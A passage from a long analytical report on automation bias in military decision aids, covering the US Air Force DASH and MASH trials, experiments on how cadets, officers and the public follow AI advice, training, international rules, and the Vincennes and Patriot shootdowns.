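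This calculation assumes that errors in different options are independent. In DASH 2, however, many errors probably had a common cause. One adjustment would have raised an aid's validity from 70% to more than 90%, which implies that a single fault caused at least two-thirds of its invalid recommendations. If that fault affects every option for a problem, moving down the list won't help. It would be quicker to ask which factors the aid considered. An operator who learns that the aid ignores cloud can reject all the options that depend on an ordinary camera.

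Operators also have to understand the assets well enough to notice a mistake. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to fully use other services' systems. He valued the aids because they suggested options he would not have thought of, such as a satellite instead of a reconnaissance aircraft, but those are also the options he would find hardest to check. The reasons shown with the rankings made battle managers more confident, but that is not evidence that they could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

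### What the 97% in DASH 3 means

DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the most favourable published figures: 97% of the best aid's plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's. The comparison did not measure the quality of the aid's plans after people had reviewed them.

Several conditions put the human teams at a disadvantage. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most had experience of air operations, but the problems also included protecting a drifting Navy vessel and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant, with two years of training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The trial also used unclassified substitutes for the networks and performance data that participants normally use.

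People and aids received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of weapons and their chances of success. People often forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best aids retained everything. But the company behind the top-scoring aid had extensively reworked the material for its software, standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages. The 97% figure therefore reflects human preparation as well as the aid's planning. In a real operation, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the information changed, and the time spent should count as planning time.

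The 97% is also the best result from several aids, and the Air Force has not published the others' scores. Choosing the best score exaggerates performance even if all the aids are equally good. Suppose seven aids each produce viable plans 85% of the time, and evaluators score 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores will average about 93% by luck alone. That effect is too small to explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but a commander who buys one of these aids should not expect 97%.

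DASH 3 also did not fully test the weakness that Claude described in DASH 2. According to Henley, the simulation did not fully include weather, and staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. An aid could therefore have scored 97% and still have chosen the wrong sensor for cloudy conditions. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, which is encouraging, but an aid can choose the wrong sensor without inventing anything.

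Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the aids was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out.

It is unclear whether people who produced viable plans only 48% of the time could judge the aids' plans. Checking a plan can be easier than writing one, so they may still recognise a bad plan, but they may also lack the knowledge needed to find the fault.

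With an aid this accurate, reviewers who did as well as Mercado's participants with the fullest display would catch two or three bad plans in every 100 but also reject about 11 good ones. The review is worthwhile if a bad plan does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which is likely when lives are at stake. It is also worthwhile if another good plan is ready to replace each one they reject.

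Henley reports that participants' trust grew during the trial as they saw how quickly the aids produced usable plans. Speed is a good reason to use an aid for first drafts, but operators can't tell from speed which drafts are sound.

### Linking the aids together in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined several kinds of decision aid in a trial called MASH, the "multi-decision" version of DASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes three linked functions. The first recommended an action against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for that action, and the third added the supporting assets needed to carry it out. The Air Force Research Laboratory supplied software that let different companies' aids exchange data, and operators saw the same interface whichever aids were running.

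Linking aids in this way can save an operator from copying information between them, but it also passes errors along. If each of the three aids were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73% of the time. An operator who sees only the final plan might find well-chosen weapons and support for an action that was wrong from the start. Letting the operator approve the action before the second aid begins would catch such an error sooner, but would add another pause.

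One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task the week before, and that with the aids it could complete five or six in that time, or roughly one every ten minutes. If the aids were as fast as those in DASH 3, which took under a minute, people's own work took up most of the ten minutes, and faster software would save little more time.

This is one team's experience, and the team had gained practice by the second week, so the software was not the only change. Developers sat behind the operators and revised the aids in response to their comments. Operators who help develop an aid learn its weak points. A crew that receives the finished product will lack that knowledge, so it may catch fewer errors than the crews in these trials did.

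An air battle manager often prepares options for someone else to approve. Ohlund pointed out that battle managers do not have the authority to order space or cyber operations, so they present options to the commander who does. The commander's approval adds a second human check, but the commander may assume that the battle manager has already examined every option. If the battle manager relied on the aid's ranking, neither of them may have examined the options closely.

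In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the MASH data was still under way but that early trends showed faster decisions and more viable options.

Another DASH trial followed in July 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes the trial's aim as building interchangeable aids that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. A Space Force member led the crew, and the scenarios changed the rules of engagement while the crew was working. Such changes test whether an aid's plans follow the new rules and whether operators notice plans that don't.

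Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the crew completed runs with and without the aids while software showed measurements of the process. Her article gives no performance figures. Ohlund said the programme was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These are more realistic but harder to score, because evaluators may disagree about whether an operator was right to reject a plan.

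### Whether operators caught the bad plans

The published results of the DASH and MASH trials cover speed, the number of options and, in some cases, the quality of what the aids produced. They do not include how often operators caught bad plans or rejected good ones in any of the trials. Operators in MASH looked for flaws in the aids' reasoning, but the published accounts do not include how many they found or missed.

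The Air Force may have some of this information. Its researchers collected data on operators' performance and workload in DASH 2, according to the U.S. Department of War. A future trial could directly measure how often operators catch faulty plans. Researchers would mix plans with known faults into the aids' lists and record which ones operators accept, how many good plans they reject and how long each decision takes. Some of the faults should be subtle, such as the wrong sensor for the weather, and some should involve assets from other services. To test for anchoring, some crews should also plan the same missions without seeing the aids' drafts.

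## Whether military personnel rely too much or too little, and what training changes

The DASH trials do not show whether military personnel follow aids too readily, so the best evidence comes from simpler tasks. In two experiments, people looked at an aircraft for a few seconds, judged whether it was friendly or hostile, received advice and could then change their answer. The participants were members of the public in one experiment and cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in the other.

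### How experience of AI affected the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a partly hidden aircraft and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, an adviser gave its own answer after the participant's. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right, so the adviser was right about half the time however they described it.

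Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to avoid both extremes. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. They measured people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it, and combined these into an index of AI background. The table shows how likely people were to switch answers after AI advice, with other characteristics held constant.

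| Measure | Lowest score | Peak of the curve | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background (all three combined) | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

The curve has the shape Horowitz and Kahn predicted, but it includes every switch, even those from a wrong answer to a right one, so it shows how much AI advice influenced people rather than how often it misled them. They describe the people with the least AI background as averse to AI and those with the most as balanced, yet the people with the most background switched even less. Their better evidence is that, among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

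The fall at the right-hand end also depends on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the background index, and the highest score was 0.86. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned, so it cannot show that a short course on AI would move novices from 20% up to the peak, as an army planning one might worry.

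Skill at the task mattered too. With an AI adviser, participants who got every practice round right later switched from their first answer about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that people use automation less when they have more confidence in themselves. But participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to keep their first answer.

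### The same task at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the task to 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide to its wings and tail.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, in 3.9% of these trials compared with 9.0%. Those rates include many trials in which the advice was right, so this error was impossible. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

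Cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). These percentages may be too low, because the overall switching rates in the paper's summary table are about twice those in its text (14% against 6.5% for cadets, and 23% against 11.6% for the public). Because the discrepancy is similar for both groups, the comparison between descriptions is more dependable than the percentages.

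Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is honest. But both kinds of adviser in this experiment were right half the time, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to accuracy. A supplier's exaggerated claims might also sway them. *Who's the real expert here?* also found that an adviser's apparent expertise strongly influenced trust. People in that experiment tended to favour human advisers, but they preferred the automated adviser when it had far better credentials.

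The cadets were more likely than the public to call AI exciting and to see many benefits in it, but less likely to think it more accurate than people. Among the public, those who agreed that AI is more accurate outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 points.

### What the 44% figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept correct advice. But these figures probably include trials in which participants agreed with the advice from the start.

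The analysis appears to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and an AI adviser appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions, which gives about 524 trials. The analysis has 516, roughly twice as many as it would have if it covered only trials in which the advice differed from the cadet's answer. The researchers define following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who answered "friendly", received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

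The first three rows of the table come from the paper. The last two are estimates that assume the advice was right in half the trials.

| Easy trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| Trials with right advice (estimate) | 258 | 796 |
| Switched to right advice (estimate) | 29 | 78 |

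The assumption fits the paper's other results. Twenty errors in 258 trials with wrong advice is 7.8%, and 143 in 796 is 18.0%, close to the adjusted rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

On these figures, about nine in ten trials with correct advice count as aversion in both groups. Any group that rarely switches would be counted as averse in just under 50% of all trials, so the similar scores are not evidence that cadets and the public were equally averse.

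How often people rejected right advice that contradicted them depends on how often their first answers were wrong. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If they stayed that accurate, right advice contradicted cadets in about 59 trials and the public in about 382. Cadets would have rejected it in roughly half of those trials and the public in four-fifths. But if both groups' first answers were right 65% of the time, cadets would have rejected it 68% of the time and the public 72%. The published figures therefore don't show whether cadets are less averse to advice than the public. The researchers could settle this with the data they have by counting only the trials in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

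For the same reason, the paper does not establish that aversion is far more common than automation bias. Keeping a first answer would have been a reasonable strategy here, because the AI was right only half the time. A cadet who was right 77% of the time would have done best to ignore the AI unless the first answer was a guess.

The automation-bias result does not have this flaw, because an error counts only if someone switched to the wrong answer. It may even understate the cadets' advantage. Their first answers were probably right more often, so they had more chances to switch to a wrong answer after wrong advice.

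### Whether training made the difference

West Point teaches every cadet about AI and about decisions in combat, and Kahn and colleagues think this may explain the result. They acknowledge that they cannot prove it, because the study had no untrained cadets for comparison and the public differed from the cadets in many other ways.

One alternative explanation is that the cadets were more skilled at the task, since they scored higher in practice. Someone who has checked the wings and tail has a reason not to switch, while someone who is guessing loses nothing on average by switching. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly, so some of its effect probably remains.

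Knowledge of AI explains less than the public's curve suggests. Cadets scored higher than the public on the AI background index, averaging 0.41 against 0.25. But once the analysis controlled for group, people with more AI background were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice.

One survey also took place in 2022 and the other in 2025, and many people first used AI chatbots in between. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample. They had also chosen a military career and been admitted to West Point before its training could affect them.

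Cadets are also not a random sample of officers. They have not yet led units in combat or worked for years with an aid that is usually right. The researchers invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The task could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice a threat that the adviser had failed to mention.

A better test of training would be to give a randomly chosen group of cadets a lesson on how decision aids fail, then give all the cadets the task. If the group that had the lesson followed wrong advice less often, without rejecting correct advice more often, the academy would have good evidence that the lesson worked.

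### Experienced officers and special operations personnel

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint experiment, which combines features at random in a series of descriptions and measures how much each feature changes people's answers. In October 2023, the officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopted a new AI technology. The descriptions varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulation, and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

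Officers' trust averaged 0.70 for technology with the highest precision, 0.62 with the middle level and 0.59 with the lowest. They trusted AI more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes, and more when people kept some control over it. International regulation also raised their trust. Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines.

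These results show that officers care about accuracy when they are told how accurate a system is, but not whether they would notice that an aid had become less accurate or reject its bad recommendations. Ratings at the highest and lowest precision differ by less than half a point on the original five-point scale. Because the descriptions included casualties and the technology's contribution to the mission, officers judged it partly by results an operator would not know when deciding whether to follow its advice.

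*Leading the Convoy* measured choices instead of ratings. The participants were 29 special operations personnel (average age 38) and 126 students (average age 19). They chose among three routes for a military convoy: one recommended by a human adviser, one by an automated tool, and one by neither. A significantly larger share of the military group than of the students chose the route without a recommendation, which the researchers counted as relying on oneself. The military group also rated the situation as less risky and the task as less demanding.

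Military participants were less likely than students to follow either the automated tool or the human adviser, although neither difference was statistically significant. West Point cadets also switched less often than the public in response to both kinds of adviser. Military personnel may therefore be harder to persuade in general, rather than especially wary of machines. This protects them from bad advice but may also lead them to reject good advice. In the convoy task, choosing the third route helped only if it was better than the two recommended ones.

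The convoy experiment can't separate the effect of military experience from that of age, because the two groups' average ages differed by 19 years. Simons-Rudolph and Mayhorn describe an earlier convoy experiment with 126 participants, apparently the same students, so the two groups may also have taken part at different times.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. Training an operator to question an aid will achieve little if the unit's procedures require everyone to accept its output. For example, Horowitz and Kahn note that before the Patriot accidents of 2003, established practice favoured the system's automatic settings.

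The most direct form of training is to let operators see the aid make mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process, using an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Participants who had met the aid's errors in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. But even after this training, people still checked less than they needed to.

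A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is another reason to expect training to help, because a reliable aid gives its operators little practice at catching mistakes. If the aid is right 95% of the time, a trainee has a 36% chance of seeing no errors in 20 recommendations, so instructors have to stage some.

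Staged errors can also make operators trust an aid too little. If half the recommendations in training are wrong, operators may expect the same in service and reject good advice, as the students studied by Dzindolet and colleagues did after seeing an aid fail. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees that errors will be rarer in service and by explaining the cause of each error, such as jamming.

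Training should also include good recommendations that look strange, such as the larger, more distant drone that was the right choice in fog. Instructors could then score how many good recommendations trainees accept as well as how many bad ones they catch. A course that led trainees to reject 20 more bad recommendations and 40 more good ones would look successful if instructors counted only the bad ones caught.

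### Answering before seeing the advice

Operators could also commit to an answer before the aid shows its own, which makes them look at the evidence first.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of controlling when people see an AI's recommendation, with 199 people who made decisions about the carbohydrates in meals. One group answered before seeing the recommendation, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request. Taken together, these procedures reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the procedures that reduced over-reliance most, so a unit that let crews choose their own might lose the benefit.

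In the aircraft-identification experiments, everyone answered before seeing the advice. This procedure may partly explain the low rate at which cadets followed wrong advice. The experiments can't show how much it contributed, because no group saw the advice first.

Committing first can also make people cling to their own answer. If an operator is right 75% of the time and an aid 84.5%, on decisions with two options and with independent errors, they will disagree in about 33 of every 100 decisions. The aid will be right in about 21 of those and the operator in about 12. If committing first makes the operator equally more stubborn in every disagreement, it will cause nearly two errors for each one it prevents. It helps only if looking at the evidence first makes the operator better at judging when to overrule the aid.

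When an operator has no time to work out a full answer before seeing the aid's recommendation, making a smaller judgment first might still help. For example, the operator could mark the most dangerous missile before the aid shows how it would divide the interceptors. If the aid assigns only one interceptor to that missile, the operator knows at once what to check. Researchers would need to test whether this catches enough bad allocations to justify the seconds it takes.

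### Trust scales in operational testing

Before a new aid enters service, testers often ask operators whether they trust it. Wojton, Porter and colleagues published a short questionnaire for this purpose in 2020, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). People rate how strongly they agree or disagree with nine statements. Some are about understanding, such as whether the person knows the system's limits, and the others are about performance, such as whether the system behaves consistently.

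Asking operators separately about an aid's performance and their understanding of it helps show whether to change the training or the aid. Operators who rate its performance highly but say they do not understand its limits may need training, while poor ratings from operators who understand it well may mean the aid itself needs work.

TOAST records what operators believe, and operators may overrate their understanding, as some participants in Frame and colleagues' study seem to have done. Testers could check the answers about understanding by asking operators to name conditions in which the aid fails, such as cloud or jamming. They could compare the answers about performance with the aid's actual error rate.

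The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) compared 17 active-duty aviators' answers to trust questionnaires with their actual use of automation. The aviators carried out several tasks at once in a simulator, with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Such comparisons are difficult with small groups, because a correlation among 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, far above the average of 0.15 in the studies Patton reviewed.

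The laboratory suggests designing systems that let operators choose when to use automation but prompt them according to their workload. An operational test of such a system would need to record when operators used the automation and whether it was right. TOAST could help explain the results.

### What the rules ask for

Governments have begun to address automation bias in rules for military AI, but they have focused mostly on weapons that can act alone. The table compares the main texts.

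| Text | What it asks for | Does it cover software that only advises? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Room for human judgement over the use of force, and operators who understand a system's limits | Only as part of a weapon system | US policy as of May 2026 |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Training that reduces the risk of automation bias | Yes | Voluntary; nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024 |
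| UN experts' text on autonomous weapons | In the May 2025 draft, measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias | Apparently not, unless the system can also engage targets | Agreed by experts in September 2026, but not a treaty |

The US directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank targets the operator has selected. Software that recommends interceptors inside an air-defence system could therefore fall under the directive. A separate program that writes courses of action or routes supply drones probably would not, though a commander might rely on it just as heavily.

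The Political Declaration applies most broadly, covering military AI capabilities in general, including decision support. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, it urges states to train both the people who use these systems and those who approve their use. Under that approach, a battle manager who selects a plan and a commander who approves it would both be trained. But the declaration leaves each state to decide what the training should contain and whether it has worked.

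The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the treaty's group of governmental experts, describes an autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Software that can only recommend a target does not fit that description.

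Some systems have both consent and automatic modes. In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explains that the test for an autonomous weapon is what the system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. On that reading, an air-defence system with both modes may count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew approves every launch. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a category of targets from which the system chooses. Approving two interceptors for a specific missile resembles the first case, while telling the system to stop any incoming missile resembles the second.

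The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. During the last negotiations, one delegation supported the draft's provisions on automation bias, according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control of a weapon.

States disagreed about what should come next. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria called for negotiations on a binding protocol and complained that a few delegations had brought major changes to the text at the last minute. Russia saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

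At the review conference in Geneva that November, the treaty's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. Talks will continue, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

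## What the record of real operations shows

It is harder to tell whether misplaced confidence caused a real accident than to measure it in an experiment, where the researcher chooses when the aid will be wrong and counts who follows it. Investigators have to reconstruct what the system showed, what the operators believed and how long they had. How well they can do this depends on the records. The US Navy had second-by-second data from the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The full reports on the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 are classified, but summaries are public. Public evidence about the Maven Smart System, software that helps US forces find and choose targets, comes mostly from journalists, officials and casualty counts.

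### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew believed

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, and flew towards the ship. About seven minutes later two missiles from the *Vincennes* hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Some later accounts say that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft and the crew rejected the identification, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion.

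The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) does not support that version. It contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, and reviews by senior officers, including Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. People had to make that judgement, so the crew had no machine identification to reject.

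Aegis held accurate data. Its recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor. The aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers queries with a code, was sending code 6760 in Mode III. Civilian aircraft use that mode, but military aircraft can use it too, so the code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one.

The crew assigned the labels. An operator first marked the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor saw a different code, 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put the F-14 label on the large screen in front of the captain.

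The military code probably came from another aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his console, but this did not make his transponder reader follow it. For almost 90 seconds, the reader kept querying a fixed area near the airfield while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from the airfield to the ship. The F-14 label therefore seems to have started when an operator attributed another aircraft's genuine code to the airliner, a mistake that a badly designed control made easy.

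The crew did contradict the data on altitude. Reports to the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, whose job included passing such reports, began to call out that the aircraft was descending, although it was still climbing.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's recordings (feet) | Altitude one operator recalled (feet) |
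|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10, as the first missile left | 12,950 | 7,800 |
| 8, as it hit | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The last column comes from testimony several people gave after the event, so it does not reliably show what they saw at the time. Fogarty traced one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the falling airliner 33 seconds after the missile hit. The ship's report that day gave the same altitude and a speed of 445 knots. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its usual corridor.

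Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously fitted the data to what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The crew had received warnings of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Fogarty also allowed that the coordinator might simply have confused range with altitude on his display, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes.

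The captain's air-warfare adviser could have caught the error by looking at the console in front of him, but he passed the reports on. He said of the people who made them, "I had no reason to doubt them." He trusted his colleagues over the console, but that does not mean he distrusted the console. If he never compared the reports with the console, a more accurate radar would not have changed what he told the captain.

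### Whether the false reports decided the outcome

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and his display still showed the surface battle. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, estimated the time for the final decision at less than a minute.

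Rogers considered more than the label. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. But the aircraft was heading for the ship, had not answered repeated warnings, and was not on the centreline of its corridor, where Rogers had seen other airliners fly. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency. He also criticised the warnings for not making clear which aircraft they were addressing.

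The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile", and Rogers would probably have acted the same way. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the data from Aegis, he might not have fired.

Crowe's argument is strong for the F-14 label but weaker for the false descent, because altitude was one of the few signs that could have distinguished a routine departure from an attack. The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was also tracking the aircraft. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as an airliner. However, the aircraft was not flying toward the *Sides*, so its captain risked less by waiting.

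When some of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the crew had misread the radar data. That is closer to the evidence than the story of a rejected identification, but it leaves out the transponder reader and the large screen, which could not show altitude as it changed. Investigators could not recover what the captain and his adviser had displayed on their own consoles. On the surviving evidence, misplaced confidence in a label and in colleagues' reports contributed to the shootdown, but Aegis had not recommended an attack.

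### The Navy's work on decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen and a way to make the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also wanted a simple indicator showing whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", so that nobody had to compare successive altitudes. Fogarty and Crist asked for research on stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also planned psychological testing for Aegis operators.

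Researchers in the Navy's programme on these problems, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), built a prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. It plotted an aircraft's past altitude and range, and listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing. A captain who was told that an aircraft was diving could have seen on such a display that it was climbing.

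In 1996, Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins reported a test in which eight experienced command teams used their existing system either by itself or together with the prototype. With the prototype, the teams exchanged significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

These results suggest that the display helped teams understand the situation. They are less informative about whether it would prevent attacks on airliners, because a display that made crews quicker to defend themselves could also make them quicker to attack the wrong aircraft. To learn whether it would have helped the *Vincennes* crew, testers would also need to count how often crews attacked or threatened harmless contacts. Eight teams are too few to measure such a rare error unless the scenarios are designed to provoke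 it.

### How Patriot batteries came to fire on friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two Patriot batteries each destroyed an allied aircraft, killing three aircrew in total. Both errors began in the software, which classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The board said that the batteries' operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. It judged this approach suitable for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited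 to a war in which friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

As with the combat-identification aid, the same software deserves less trust where real threats are rare. If Patriot's software mistook an aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 sorties, it would still make that mistake about four times in 41,000 sorties, compared with nine real missiles.

The rate of friendly fire also depends on whether one divides by engagements or by sorties. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, counts two shootdowns in 11 engagements by US units, or 18%. Dividing by sorties gives a rate of about one in 20,000. The first figure is how often a Patriot launch was a mistake, and the second is the risk to a pilot on one flight. Neither shows how often crews followed a false classification, because that would require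 also counting the tracks wrongly classified as missiles that crews recognised as false and did not fire on.

### What the Patriot crews believed

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked John Hawley to study the shootdowns. Vane worried that operators paid too little attention to what their displays showed and had an "absolute trust in automation". In 2004 Hawley's team read the reports of the boards of inquiry, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

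Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question", which had grown stronger after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but training and procedures did not reflect this. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse the two, and they trusted it too much partly because nobody had shown them the test evidence.

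Training also left crews badly prepared to disagree with the software. They practised set routines, and evaluators passed them for performing those routines correctly, so a crew could be quick and accurate in every drill without having practised the important decision of when to refuse a launch. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key control positions, while successive upgrades had changed the job from operating the system by hand to supervising its automatic functions.

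Like the experiments on automation bias, Hawley's account suggests that people check less when they expect an aid to be right. It is stronger evidence about the Patriot community than about individual operators, because he set out to explain how the air-defence branch reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, and deliberately did not retrace each operator's actions. He also warns against putting too much of the blame on the operators, who largely did what the Army had taught them.

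### Whether a sceptical crew could have held fire

In the Tornado's case, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. That is longer than the 15 seconds Cummings and colleagues gave for a Patriot veto, but the crew had little information to check in that time. The Tornado's transponder did not answer the battery's query. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio link through a neighbouring unit and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

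The Defense Science Board found the same weaknesses across the force. The military transponder system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and air-defence systems often did not share what they detected. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". An operator in that position may doubt the software but have no evidence that it is wrong. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, so Patriot's software was not the only source of mistaken identity in that campaign.

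Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that people had the final say over firing in both shootdowns, and that Army investigators considered automation bias a factor. This does not necessarily contradict the board's description of a largely automatic procedure, since a crew with full authority to refuse may still approve whatever the system proposes.
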